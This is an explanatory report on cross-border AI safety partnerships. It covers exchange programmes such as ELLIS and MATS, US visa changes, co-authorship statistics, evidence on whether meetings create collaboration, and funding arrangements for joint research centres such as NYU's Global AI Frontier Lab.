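# International university and research-centre partnerships for AI safety

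## What cross-border AI safety partnerships are and why they exist

In a cross-border AI safety partnership, universities, research centres or public bodies in two or more countries work together to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. These partnerships range from two researchers writing a paper to organisations with staff, a budget and governments as members. Ministers took up the idea at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the attending countries signed a declaration calling many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Several governments have since founded AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and fund or conduct safety research. These institutes now work with one another and with universities.

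### AI safety and responsible AI

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes testing systems for dangerous abilities, alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), monitoring and safeguards. Responsible AI is a broader effort to make AI fair, transparent, lawful and useful. The two overlap. For example, a hospital system that missed heart attacks in women would be unfair and would also cause deaths. But researchers in the two fields mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that more than 80% of collaborations were within either the safety community or the ethics community.

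The difference matters when judging what a partnership has achieved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, reviews the science on what general-purpose AI systems can do and what risks they carry. Its contributors work at institutions including the University of California, Berkeley, Maastricht University and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Singer and Munga (2026) call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date in a Carnegie Endowment notice of the same title, though Singer is a contributor to the report. A fair test of such a report is whether it gets the evidence on serious risks right and whether governments act on it.

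The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health is a responsible AI project. It should be judged by whether health ministries and hospitals adopt it and treat patients better as a result. It could succeed by that standard and still do nothing about an AI system that helps someone build a weapon. A funder who paid for AI safety work and received guidance like this would have a useful document that didn't address the risks they wanted to reduce.

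The same ambiguity affects the statistics. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, explains in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field has no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it, so ETO wrote its own definition. That definition is broad enough that the clusters of safety research listed in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness and gender bias. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, puts ethics and fairness in a separate class and finds 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 accepted from 2019 to 2026. A joint project on gender bias in hiring software would probably raise its countries' safety totals in ETO's data but not the conference count.

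### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Partnership announcements use "coordination", "collaboration" and "cooperation" loosely. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) define them in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Coordination is when several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently and in parallel. Collaboration is when they pursue shared goals jointly. Cooperation covers both.

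Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed their intention to steer AI towards beneficial uses, without any joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is the joint testing of OpenAI's o1 by the US and UK AI safety institutes before its release.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about these terms, and they use them inconsistently themselves. They call the interim international safety report, published in May 2024 with the backing of 30 countries, a "collaborative effort", and shortly afterwards cite it as evidence that diverse states can "coordinate". By their definitions it was collaboration, because the parties produced one text together. The practical test for any announced partnership is whether the partners make or do something jointly or continue to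 work separately.

### The forms, in order of commitment

Partnerships come in six main forms. The arrangements for paying vary from case to case, so the last column gives the usual pattern.

| Form | What the partners share | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Ideas, data and the credit for a paper | Each author's own employer or grant-giver |
| Memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intent to cooperate | A list of things they hope to do together | Nobody yet: the document usually commits neither side to spend money |
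| Exchange of people | A researcher's time and know-how, for weeks or years | The home employer, the host or a fellowship funder, as they agree |
| Joint call, a grant competition run by funders in two or more countries | The competition itself, and research teams that span the countries | The participating funders, often each for the researchers in its own country |
| Joint centre | Leadership, staff or budget | The partner institutions and the governments or donors behind them |
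| Intergovernmental support centre | Staff and project management for an international body's experts | The government of the country that hosts the centre |

The best-known support centres are the three that serve the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental partnership launched in 2020. They are in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo.

These partnerships are listed by level of commitment, which is a poor guide to output. A memorandum binds two institutions but may lead to nothing, whereas co-authors who bind only themselves still produce a paper. Bucknall and colleagues' paper, for example, has 22 authors at institutions in Britain, the United States, Canada and France. It acknowledges funding for only one of them, who had a fellowship from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, and a corporate research award. The others presumably worked on it under existing salaries or grants. Co-authorship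 is so common because it needs little dedicated funding, but this also makes it fragile, since no institution has promised to keep it going.

### Why researchers and governments work across borders

Politicians most often justify these partnerships by arguing that AI's harms cross borders. A system built in one country can help a criminal gang in another, where the authorities have no power over the developer. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading Chinese and Western scientists called AI safety a "global public good" in a statement printed in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In economics, a public good is one that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Countries tend to underfund such goods because each can wait for others to provide them. To address this, the scientists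 proposed global funds for safety and verification research that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

This argument shows that countries share an interest in the results of safety research, but not that they need to do the research together, since one country can do the work alone and publish it. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans had developed the devices without needing a joint laboratory, and both sides were safer once the Soviets had the idea.

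A better reason to do the research together is that no country has all the researchers. According to ETO's *AI safety*, 21% of English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 have an author at an American organisation and 12% have one at a Chinese organisation. Germany follows with 5%, the United Kingdom and India with 4% each, and Canada with 3%. Among organisations, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most articles, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Some tasks also need local knowledge. To find out whether a chatbot behaves as safely in Swahili as in English, a laboratory needs people who speak Swahili and know what would count as a dangerous or insulting answer.

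It is harder to say whether cross-border teams do better work. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* reports that they do, based on an analysis of some five million AI papers. But it covers AI research in general, not AI safety specifically, and some of the advantage may have existed before the partnerships began, because strong researchers find it easier to attract strong partners abroad.

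A third reason is cost, because some safety experiments need large models, which take more computing power than most universities can buy. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states working together on safety might need to build a shared computing cluster, which they compare to the particle-physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station.

Trust seems the strongest of the four arguments, because working together makes the result more credible. If two governments agree to limit the size of the AI models that their companies train, each needs a way to check the other. Neither will rely on a method that the other designed alone, so both sides must have helped build it, or at least have tried and failed to break it. The Venice scientists asked for international teams to develop and stress-test verification methods for this reason. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent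 in the Joint Verification Experiment, where their work together on nuclear verification methods made progress on arms control possible. Trust also matters for written reviews. A review of AI risks written entirely in Washington would carry less weight in Beijing or Nairobi than an identical one with authors from all three places.

### The case for national work

International projects are slow. ITER, the fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together to share the cost, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. The comparison is limited, because most AI safety work is nothing like an enormous construction project. But even a written review takes time. The second international safety report came out in February 2026, a year after planning began, and the literature it had to cover was growing quickly.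 *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 370 safety papers at conferences in 2024 and 744 in 2025. By contrast, a national team with one employer and one approval process can respond to a new model in weeks.

Secrecy is a firmer obstacle. To judge whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which information would really help, and governments guard that knowledge closely. Bucknall and colleagues give a similar example from computer security, where estimating the threat that AI-assisted hacking poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A state might hesitate to share this knowledge with an ally, and sharing it with a rival would be much more dangerous. The obstacle applies only to some subjects, since partners can test whether a model produces false or biased content without revealing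 secrets like these.

Accountability is another reason to work nationally. A national institute answers to one government and one set of auditors, so if it wrongly clears a dangerous system, the public knows whom to blame. When a project has five funders in five countries, each can blame the other four. International bodies also generally can't compel companies to act. Even the Venice scientists, who wanted a new international body, wanted developers to demonstrate the safety of their systems to domestic authorities and states to require testing and independent audits.

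These objections mostly apply to different work than the arguments for partnership do. A government that has to test a new model for weapons knowledge quickly has good reason to do it without foreign partners. But methods for checking compliance with an agreement, and assessments that many governments have to believe, lose much of their value when one country produces them alone.

### How much safety research is international

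Less than the talk of global cooperation would suggest, at least for the United States. Bucknall and colleagues used ETO's data to chart the foreign co-authors of American safety researchers. China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest foreign partner in 2017 and has kept that place since, with 2022 the last year charted because the later data were incomplete. Yet a significant majority of the American papers had no foreign co-author at all. (The sentence in the paper could also mean that Americans working without foreigners produce most of the world's safety research. ETO's counts rule that out, since well under half of all safety articles have an American author.)

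The chart counts a paper with authors from several countries once for each country. If 10 of 100 American papers had a Chinese co-author only and another 10 had both a Chinese and a British co-author, the chart would show 20% for China and 10% for Britain. These add up to 30%, but only 20% of the papers have any foreign co-author. The sum of the national figures is therefore an upper limit on the true international share, and the gap between them grows as large multi-country teams write more of the papers.

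Neither of the main newer counts gives a co-authorship rate. The conference count runs into 2026 but does not sort papers by country. ETO's latest table covers 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 articles with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one. It again counts joint papers in both rows, so readers cannot calculate from the totals how many papers had authors from both countries.

ETO's editions also can't be combined to show a trend. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports American authors on 30% of about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500 articles. The later edition gives 21%, or fewer than 12,000. The number should have risen, because the later window replaces a low-output year with a high-output one and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. But ETO had improved its data on authors' affiliations and expanded its classification of research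 fields between the two editions, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that international collaborations accounted for nearly 50% of papers across AI research as a whole in 2020, in a set of almost 500,000 from selected journals and conferences. Comparing this with the figure for safety research doesn't show that safety research is unusually domestic, because the safety figure covers only the United States, where researchers have far more potential partners at home than researchers in Denmark or Singapore do.

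The choice of measure can also change how international research appears. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) scores each paper by the share of its author pairs that join people in different countries. A paper with *n* authors has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three authors in Boston and one in Toronto make six pairs, three of which cross the border, so the paper scores 0.5. With nine authors in Boston and one in Toronto, the score falls to 0.2 because only 9 of the 45 pairs cross the border. A simple count of papers treats both as fully international.

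Research on responsible AI has a different pattern of partners. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, finds that the United States dominates output and has the most international collaboration, but that collaboration is mostly among a few Western countries. Chinese researchers, the Americans' largest foreign partners in ETO's broad safety category, account for only 1.5% of authors in the study's general fairness category, and the Global South is largely missing from the network.

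## Exchanging people: visits, secondments, shared doctorates and fellowships

Scientists mostly choose collaborators they already know, often at their own institution. Exchange programmes try to widen that circle by paying students, professors or government employees to work abroad for anywhere from a month to several years.

### Four designs

The simplest exchange is a research visit. TAILOR, an EU-funded network of laboratories working on trustworthy AI, paid for visits through its Connectivity Fund. Applicants had to live in Europe and have a letter of invitation from the host. Each visit had to be between a laboratory in the network and one outside it. The fund took its last applications in April 2024, according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund*.

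ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, runs a shared doctorate. On its academic track, each student has supervisors in two countries and spends at least six months with the second supervisor. ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process* call the doctorate a "meta PhD program" because ELLIS neither employs the students nor grants their degrees. A European university grants the degree and may also employ the student.

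MATS is a nonprofit that runs a research fellowship in AI safety. It places fellows with mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from independent research groups. MATS accepts all nationalities and reports that roughly half its fellows are international.

A secondment is a temporary posting to another institution while the home employer keeps the person's job open. It suits public bodies such as AI safety institutes, whose staff have skills that are hard to replace. The 2024 agreement between Britain and Canada on AI safety, for example, includes plans for secondments between the two countries.

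| Design | Where | How long | Who pays for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research visit (TAILOR) | Two European laboratories | 1 to 12 months | The fund paid the visitor's costs |
| Shared doctorate (ELLIS, academic track) | Usually two European countries | A full doctorate, including at least 6 months abroad | The university or the supervisor's grant pays the student; ELLIS offers a small travel grant |
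| Safety fellowship (MATS) | Berkeley or London, occasionally remote | 12 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 months more | MATS pays a stipend, computing, housing, meals and travel |
| Secondment | The host institution | As the two employers agree | Usually the home employer pays the salary, sometimes with repayment from the host |

Only MATS is specifically for AI safety. TAILOR's subject is closer to responsible AI, and an ELLIS student can work on any part of machine learning. A government that wanted more safety researchers could copy the structure of TAILOR or ELLIS, but would have to restrict the topics to safety.

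MATS is also expensive. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it offers $6,400 a month plus a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical fellows. Over 12 weeks, that could come to about $67,000 per person, before housing, food, flights and staff. The summer 2026 cohort got $15,000 and a computing budget of $12,000.

MATS reports more than 215 publications over four years and says that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. These are its own figures, and they have no comparison group. MATS selects people who already want to do this work, and some of them would have found safety jobs without it. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test of what the funding achieves. The most recent ELLIS admission round attracted more than 3,100 interested candidates, which shows demand for the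 programme but not whether the six months abroad improve anyone's research.

### One exchange from start to finish

A doctoral student in Munich who plans to spend six months in Lisbon through ELLIS starts by finding two supervisors. In the latest round, supervisors interviewed shortlisted candidates until mid-February and had to tell ELLIS by 1 May whom they had recruited. The student then had until 15 September to find a second supervisor. Lin, who took this route, first matched with Hinrich Schütze at LMU Munich. Schütze recommended several possible second supervisors, and Lin's first choice, André Martins at IST in Portugal, agreed.

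This worked for Lin, but a student whose first supervisor knows few people abroad will have a shorter list. MATS relies less on personal contacts. Applicants rank the research groups they want to join, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to decide on offers.

ELLIS does not fund the doctorate, so a supervisor's offer may depend on winning a grant elsewhere. The university must also admit the student, and if it refuses, the student loses the ELLIS place too. ELLIS Amsterdam says the host institution and a mobility grant normally pay for the stay abroad. But ELLIS caps its own travel grant at €2,500 per person for the whole doctorate, which is about €417 a month if spread over six months. That won't go far if the student has to keep a room in Munich while renting one in Lisbon, so students without savings may have to stay at home.

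Insurance is easy to overlook. The student's employer is in Germany and the daily supervisor in Portugal, so the two universities need to agree in advance who is liable for a laboratory accident and whether the student's health insurance applies abroad. A student who isn't an EU citizen may also need permission from Portugal for a stay this long.

Access to systems and data is a bigger problem in AI safety than in most of computer science. A visitor may need the host's computing cluster, an unreleased model or records of conversations in which a chatbot gave dangerous advice. Each can require separate approval, and the host may also have to screen the visitor's past affiliations. If the host starts the paperwork only when the student arrives, the student can spend much of the six months waiting. A computing budget like the one MATS provides solves only part of this, because the visitor still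 needs permission to study a company's private model.

The partners also have to agree on who owns the results. ELLIS claims no intellectual property and leaves the matter to the home and host institutions. This can cause trouble on its industry track, where the student spends at least six months with a company instead of a foreign university. Suppose the student finds a way to make the company's chatbot reveal private data. The student needs a publication to finish the doctorate, but the company wants time to fix the fault. The student has little power to insist on publishing unless an agreement signed beforehand limits the delay, say to 90 days.

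Visitors often go home with the project unfinished, and the host may close their accounts the day they leave, even if the paper still needs one more experiment. To help fellows continue their work, MATS offers an extension of 6 to 12 months, which they can spend in Berkeley, in London or working remotely. MATS says it recently accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for one. Secondments have the advantage that the person returns to a job and to colleagues who can use what they learned, but the home institution has to manage without them in the meantime. A small institute with only two or three people who can test models for biological risks loses much of that capacity if it lends one for six months.

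### Visa rules in 2025 and 2026

The biggest recent change for visiting researchers in the United States is to how long they may stay. Foreign students usually hold an F-1 visa, and exchange visitors, including MATS's foreign fellows in Berkeley, hold a J-1. For decades the government admitted both groups for "duration of status", meaning as long as they remained in their programme. If a project ran late, the university or sponsor could usually extend the stay by updating its own documents.

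The Department of Homeland Security proposed ending this system in August 2025 and published a final rule in July 2026, effective 15 September. Under the rule, officials admit students and exchange visitors for the length of their programme, up to four years (National Law Review, *More I-94 Monitoring + Timely EOS Filing for Employers*, 2026). Anyone who needs longer generally has to apply to US Citizenship and Immigration Services. F-1 students also have 30 days to leave after finishing instead of 60, the same as J-1 visitors already had.

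The four-year limit matters most for doctoral students, since American doctorates often take five years or more. Short fellowships can also cause problems, because the permitted stay depends on the programme dates in the visitor's paperwork. If that paperwork covers only the first 12 weeks, a MATS fellow who wins an extension would probably have to apply to the agency to stay in Berkeley. Sponsors could avoid this by including the possible extension in the original dates, if their programme's rules allow it.

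When family members apply together to extend their stay, they all receive the shortest period available to any one of them, according to National Law Review's *“Duration of Status” for F, J, Some I Nonimmigrants Ends* (2026). A researcher could therefore lose months of permitted stay because a child's passport expires early.

Some people can't get a visa at all. President Trump's proclamation of June 2025 suspended J-1 visas, with exceptions, for nationals of 19 countries, and a second proclamation that December added others, including Nigeria. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B work visas for people outside the country. The payment makes it much more expensive for an American laboratory to hire a former visitor who has gone home, though it doesn't directly affect J-1 visits.

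Britain and Canada had simpler arrangements for short visits as of 2025. Britain allowed academics with a post at a foreign university to visit for up to 12 months to do research or take part in a formal exchange. This suits a professor on sabbatical better than a recent graduate without a university post. Canada allowed foreign researchers to work on a project at a public university for up to 120 days without a work permit. That is long enough for a summer visit, but not for the six months that ELLIS requires of a student whose second supervisor is in Canada.

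These differences affect who can use a programme's fallback options. MATS says that fellows who can't get an American visa can probably work from its London office, but it offers no visa support there. A French or Indian fellow would therefore have to arrange their own permission to work in Britain or ask to take part remotely, which MATS allows case by case.

### Does meeting in person create collaboration?

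Scientists who travel to meet each other tend to collaborate more, but they may have travelled because they already wanted to work together. To measure the effect of meeting, researchers need cases where something unrelated to the scientists' wishes determined who met whom.

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomised which researchers met one another. Harvard Medical School was offering up to $800,000 in grants for research on medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening meetings in early 2012. The experimenters randomly divided the 402 participants among 12 rooms, where they spent 90 minutes looking at one another's posters and discussing ideas. Afterwards, all participants received a booklet with everyone's contact details and posters. Pairs who had shared a room therefore differed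 from other pairs only in having had the chance to talk.

Two people in the same room had a 0.28% chance of later applying for a grant together, compared with 0.16% for two people in different rooms, an increase of 75%. The increase sounds large because the starting chance was so low. With about 33 people in each room, roughly 6,500 pairs shared one, so the meetings produced about eight additional pairs of applicants. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 112%. Still, the meetings lasted only 90 minutes, and their effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital.

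Distance presumably makes it harder to find partners. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) tested whether cheaper travel helps by studying routes between American cities where Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, began flying. Fares on those routes fell by 17% to 19%. The main analysis followed 758 pairs of chemists at different universities who wrote at least one paper together at some point. It compared each pair's output before and after Southwest arrived with that of pairs whose route hadn't changed at the time.

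The model estimates the expected number of joint papers for scientists *i* and *j* in year *t* as exp(*β* × *After* + *μ* + *γ*). *After* is 1 once Southwest flies the route and 0 before, *μ* captures changes that affect everyone in a given year, and *γ* captures lasting differences between pairs. The estimate of *β* was 0.505, which means joint papers rose by about 66% (e^0.505 ≈ 1.66), with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 110%. From a base of roughly 0.1 papers a year, that is about one more paper for every 15 years that a pair has the cheaper route.

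The study found no rise in collaboration before the flights began, and no effect on routes that Southwest abandoned within two years. Both results make it less likely that collaboration rose because Southwest chose cities whose universities were growing anyway. The effect was smaller in mathematics, where the corresponding estimate of 0.247 implies a rise of about 28%. That lower figure may be the better guide for AI research, because mathematicians rarely need to visit each other's equipment and many AI researchers can run experiments on a distant computer.

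Both studies suggest that meeting produces new partnerships, but neither settles whether it produces more research overall, because a scientist who gains one collaborator may drop another. *Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, offers the best evidence on that question. In August 2012, Hurricane Isaac led the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start. It had already published the programme, so the economists knew who would have attended. They compared later co-authorship among those people with co-authorship among participants in earlier years, and used another large political science conference to account for other changes over time. Their data covered 17,467 academics.

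The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing with someone else on the programme by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The drop was clearest for co-authors at different institutions. But the estimated fall in participants' total publications was 0.01 papers per person, well within the range of chance, and there were weak signs that people found other co-authors instead. Quality may have suffered, since joint papers by people who had missed the meeting appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on average. A funder who counts the new partnerships formed at a workshop will therefore overstate what the workshop added to science.

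None of these studies looked at AI safety, and none tested a long stay abroad. Two took place entirely within the United States, and about 80% of the political scientists worked there. None examined whether the resulting research made anything safer, and new co-authorships might not change how companies test their models. The findings justify bringing possible partners together before asking them to propose a project, which costs much less than a six-month visit. They don't show whether a safety institute should spend its next $60,000 on one fellow or on a workshop for 40 people.

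### Brain drain

Exchanges can harm the countries that visitors leave. If Kenya has a handful of researchers who can test a language model in Swahili and one of them takes a permanent job in San Francisco, the loss to Kenya is much greater than the gain to California. Kenya may also have paid for much of that person's education.

The programmes' design gives some support to this worry. ELLIS recruits from around the world, but its students earn European degrees and normally have both supervisors in Europe, so a student from Ghana can complete the programme without working with anyone in Ghana. MATS brings its fellows to Berkeley or London, close to the companies and research groups most likely to hire them. Its headline figure isn't broken down by country, so it doesn't distinguish someone who moves permanently to California from someone who founds a safety group in Nairobi. TAILOR avoided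 the problem by funding only researchers who already lived in Europe, but therefore did nothing for poorer countries outside Europe.

Emigration isn't always a loss to the home country. A graduate who wants to work on AI safety may find no employer at home who would pay for it, and could end up in banking instead. Some emigrants return with skills and contacts they couldn't have acquired locally. Others stay abroad but write papers with former colleagues and help those colleagues' students find places.

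What matters most is how often these ties last, and there is reason to doubt that they last by themselves. In Catalini and colleagues' study of chemists, most pairs published together only once, and only 9% did so both before and after cheaper flights arrived. These were established scientists in one rich country, with no visas to arrange. Emigrants may feel more loyalty to former colleagues than the chemists did, but they also face higher fares and more paperwork. The study also found that cheaper travel particularly helped strong scientists in weaker local research environments. If the same holds across borders, paying for regular trips home could do a lot for the people who stayed behind.

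Governments sometimes try to make exchange visitors return home. The United States requires certain J-1 visitors, including many with government funding, to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B visa or settle permanently. This rule helps the home country get its researchers back, but it doesn't create jobs for them there. A researcher who returns to a university with no computing budget may spend the two years waiting to leave.

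Fellowships for people in lower-income countries could instead take place in those countries. MATS's model suggests that this is feasible, since mentors usually meet fellows for only an hour or so a week and otherwise exchange messages online. A mentor in London could do that with a fellow in Accra. The fellow would miss daily contact with others in the field, which the Harvard experiment suggests is valuable. The money saved on housing in Berkeley could restore some of that contact by paying for a shared office in Accra and a few weeks abroad each year. Whatever the design, the funder should record where fellows live three years later and whether they still publish with anyone at home, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the programme is building up safety research in poorer countries or recruiting from them.

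## Joint research centres: who owns, funds and runs them

A joint centre, whose partners share leadership, staff or budget, can keep a collaboration going for years, whereas an exchange ends when the visitor goes home. But the centre's founders have to agree on much more beforehand, including who employs the staff, who owns the results and who pays once the first grant runs out.

### The choices that define a centre

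Founders must choose between one site and several. At a single site, researchers can meet every day, and the Harvard experiment on grant applicants suggests that even a short meeting creates some new partnerships. But foreign members have to move, and the host country keeps most of the jobs and equipment. Several sites let everyone stay where they are, but researchers may keep working with the colleagues they already had.

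The centre also needs a legal tie to its funders. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, written by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues in May 2022, compares three forms that the US government already uses. They wrote it for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which wanted several governments to found an AI research institute together.

In a cooperative agreement, a public funder gives money to a university or nonprofit and stays involved in the work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), an American research funder, supports its national AI institutes this way. Each institute gets up to $4 million a year for up to five years and can then compete for another five. NSF reviews the institutes every year but doesn't own their facilities, and the institutes have a lot of freedom in hiring. Foreign organisations can take part by sending staff to work on particular projects.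 Cooperative agreements are quick to set up but provide small sums.

A federally funded research and development centre takes longer to create and is usually much bigger. The government owns it and contracts a university, company or nonprofit to run it. Stanford University runs one, the SLAC particle accelerator laboratory, which received $1.73 billion over five years. The funding is stable, but the centre's main client is always the US government, and foreign researchers may not get access to sensitive government data that American staff can use.

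Two governments can also pay equal amounts into an endowment and spend the interest, mostly on grants. This protects researchers from annual budget fights, but the income may not keep up with costs. Nobody has added to the endowment of the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation since 1984. At 3% inflation, a fixed income would have lost about two-thirds of its buying power between then and 2022.

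Classified work limits whom a centre can hire. Zhang and colleagues note that NSF centres mostly do unclassified research, so foreigners without an American security clearance can work there. A joint centre that tested AI systems for knowledge useful in biological weapons might need classified information, and would then have to exclude many of the foreign researchers it was set up to bring in.

Partners normally keep the intellectual property they owned before the project. They can give ownership of new results to whoever produced them, which is the default in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, or they can share it. The consequences of sharing vary by country. Co-owners of an American patent can each license it without asking the others, but co-owners of a Japanese patent need one another's consent. Two universities that patent the same invention in both countries will therefore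 have different rights in each unless they agree otherwise.

Publication often matters more than patents in safety research, so the founding agreement should limit how long a sponsor can delay a paper, as should a doctoral student's agreement with a company. Zhang and colleagues recommend settling default terms on intellectual property, privacy and data sharing when the centre is founded, so that researchers don't have to renegotiate them for every project.

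The same paper suggests renting computing power from commercial cloud companies at first and building shared machines later. Renting lets the work start at once, but it can create a conflict of interest if the cloud company also sells the AI models that the centre tests.

If a funder leaves, the universities can usually keep the professors, whose salaries they already pay. Postdoctoral researchers, engineers and administrators paid from project funds are more likely to lose their jobs, which also puts the datasets and websites they maintain at risk.

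The founders of the following six centres made these choices in different ways. The last column separates work already under way from plans.

| Centre | Who pays | Term | Work to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Frontier Lab, New York | South Korea's science ministry and New York University | Five years from 2024 | Visiting researchers and a seminar series |
| Carnegie Mellon and Keio | Arm, SoftBank, Microsoft and Japanese companies | Keio's centre runs to March 2029 | Workshops and early research, including a robotics project |
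| Washington and Tsukuba | Amazon and NVIDIA | Ten years from 2024 | Eight projects chosen in 2025 |
| ELSA, Europe | The EU, Britain and Switzerland | September 2022 to August 2026 | More than 200 papers and a testing platform |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Private donors | Since 2016 | Technical safety research and annual workshops |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Cape Town | Britain and Canada | Since September 2025 | Aims and leaders at launch, but no results yet |

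### One site with foreign money

The Global AI Frontier Lab belongs to New York University (NYU) and occupies a full floor in Brooklyn. South Korea's science ministry set aside 45 billion won ($33.8 million) for its first five years, and NYU planned to contribute $31.5 million, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea’s science ministry opens joint AI research lab with NYU* (2024). The two contributions total about $13 million a year, more than three times the maximum the US National Science Foundation gives any of its national AI institutes.

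South Korea pays slightly more than half of the lab's costs, yet both directors, Yann LeCun and Kyunghyun Cho, are NYU professors, and the lab sits directly under the NYU president's office. In return, South Korea mainly gets access for its researchers. Korean professors and doctoral students make long visits to Brooklyn, and the ministry asked researchers in Korea to form a consortium for the joint work. Daum's *Korean gov’t opens AI lab in New York with NYU* lists five universities whose faculty could join, including Seoul National University and KAIST, a science and technology university. Whether this is a good deal for Korea depends a lot on whether the visitors go home, because NYU or a company in New York could hire the best of them.

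The lab is separate from the memo NYU and KAIST signed the same month to create a joint graduate degree in AI, with research groups led by one professor from each university, according to NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2024). The lab involves more Korean universities and has its own budget.

Money and space were easier to arrange than contact between researchers. By the autumn of 2024 the lab had its rooms and its first Korean visitors, but, as Cho recounts in *Global AI Frontier Lab at New York University* (2025), the visitors and their hosts didn't automatically get to know each other. The directors started a seminar every other week to help with this. In New York people have dinner together and listen to a talk on Monday evening, while colleagues in Korea join by video on Tuesday morning. Most of the first speakers were visitors from Korea, so that NYU researchers would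 learn about their work.

The lab's three research themes are fundamental research, health care, and "trustworthy and responsible AI". Three of the seven seminars in spring 2025 were labelled responsible AI. They covered making language models more reliable by having them retrieve information, using language models in law, and using deep learning to study causes. Judging by their titles, none was mainly about preventing serious harm, although reliability bears on safety.

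The lab is clearly operating, but its visitors and seminars are only a means to new collaboration. Papers by Korean and NYU researchers who had never worked together before would be much better evidence that the lab is doing what its funders paid for.

### Paired universities with company money

In April 2024 the US commerce secretary hosted a ceremony in Washington, DC, for two new US-Japan university partnerships. One joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh with Keio University in Tokyo, and the other joined the University of Washington in Seattle with the University of Tsukuba. Companies pledged $110 million for the two together, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Joins $110M U.S.-Japan Partnership To Accelerate AI Innovation*. The technology news site GeekWire reported that Amazon and NVIDIA each put $25 million into the Washington and Tsukuba partnership. That leaves about $60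 million for Carnegie Mellon and Keio.

The partners handle their money more separately than the headline figure suggests. In May 2025, 13 months after the ceremony, the chip designer Arm and its majority owner SoftBank announced $15.5 million for Carnegie Mellon. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Arm and SoftBank Group Contribute USD 15.5 Million to Advance AI* (2025), the money covers fellowships for Carnegie Mellon's doctoral students, access to Arm's chip designs and tools, internships, and research with Keio. Keio has its own AI centre, with nine corporate members and three professors as principal investigators. Keio University's *Keio AI Research Center* (2026) gives its term as September 2024 to March 2029. The two universities share research themes and meet regularly, but either could lose its funding without affecting the other's.

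Researchers from Keio and Carnegie Mellon held a workshop in Pittsburgh in November 2024 and another near Tokyo in April 2025, which drew about 100 people (Keio University, 2025). In September 2025 the presidents of both universities met in Pittsburgh, where Keio's corporate partners discussed sending their own researchers (Keio University, *Report on Visit to Carnegie Mellon University to Deepen Partnership*, 2025). The researchers also have a joint project on robots that understand their own abilities well enough to do household tasks.

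The partnership's four research areas are learning from several languages and kinds of data, robotics, AI that works alongside people, and scientific discovery. AI safety is not one of them, but some of the work could make systems safer. For example, a robot that can detect that a pan of boiling water is too heavy to lift is less likely to drop it on someone. The partners also plan to study why language models produce false information when analysing images. But a government that counted the whole $60 million as safety research would greatly overstate the partnership's safety funding.

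The Cross-Pacific AI Initiative (X-PAI) is a ten-year partnership between Washington and Tsukuba. If the universities split its $50 million evenly, each will receive an average of $2.5 million a year. According to X-PAI's *Call for proposals*, committees with members from both universities rank the proposals, and the sponsors, Amazon and NVIDIA, then decide which to fund.

The companies also decide whether to provide support as a gift, a sponsored research contract or computing time. A company that makes a gift usually gets no right to the results, whereas a research contract normally sets out what the researchers must deliver and who can use their inventions. Applicants had to list expected results, including any patents, before they knew which kind of support they would get. X-PAI advised them to budget as if the support would be a gift.

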